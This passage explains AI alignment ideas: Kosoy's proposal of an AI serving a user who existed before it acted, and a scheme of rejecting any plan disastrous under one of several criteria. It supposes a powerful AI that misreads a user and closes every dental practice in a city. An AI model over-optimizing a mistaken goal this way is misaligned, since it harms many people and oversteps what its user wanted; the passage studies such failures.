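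Kosoy's proposal removes this incentive by having the AI serve a user who existed before it began to act, since building more agents doesn't change who that user was. The proposal doesn't remove errors in what the AI takes the user to want, and strong optimization can magnify those too. A weak assistant that believed Ada wanted to avoid dentists would cancel a few appointments, while a very powerful one might close every dental practice in the city. The powerful one might also reach outcomes like the strange Go position, where her past behaviour gives no evidence of what she wants.

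The AI could instead keep several defensible criteria and reject any plan that is disastrous under at least one of them. It would reject the thermostat plan, which ruins people's lives and is therefore disastrous under the criterion that gives thermostats no weight. Too many criteria would rule out almost every plan, while too few could let a harmful one through. The designers would have to choose which criteria to include, and the AI would need to ask people when those criteria conflicted. The criteria would rarely conflict over an ordinary request, such as making Ada's tea.
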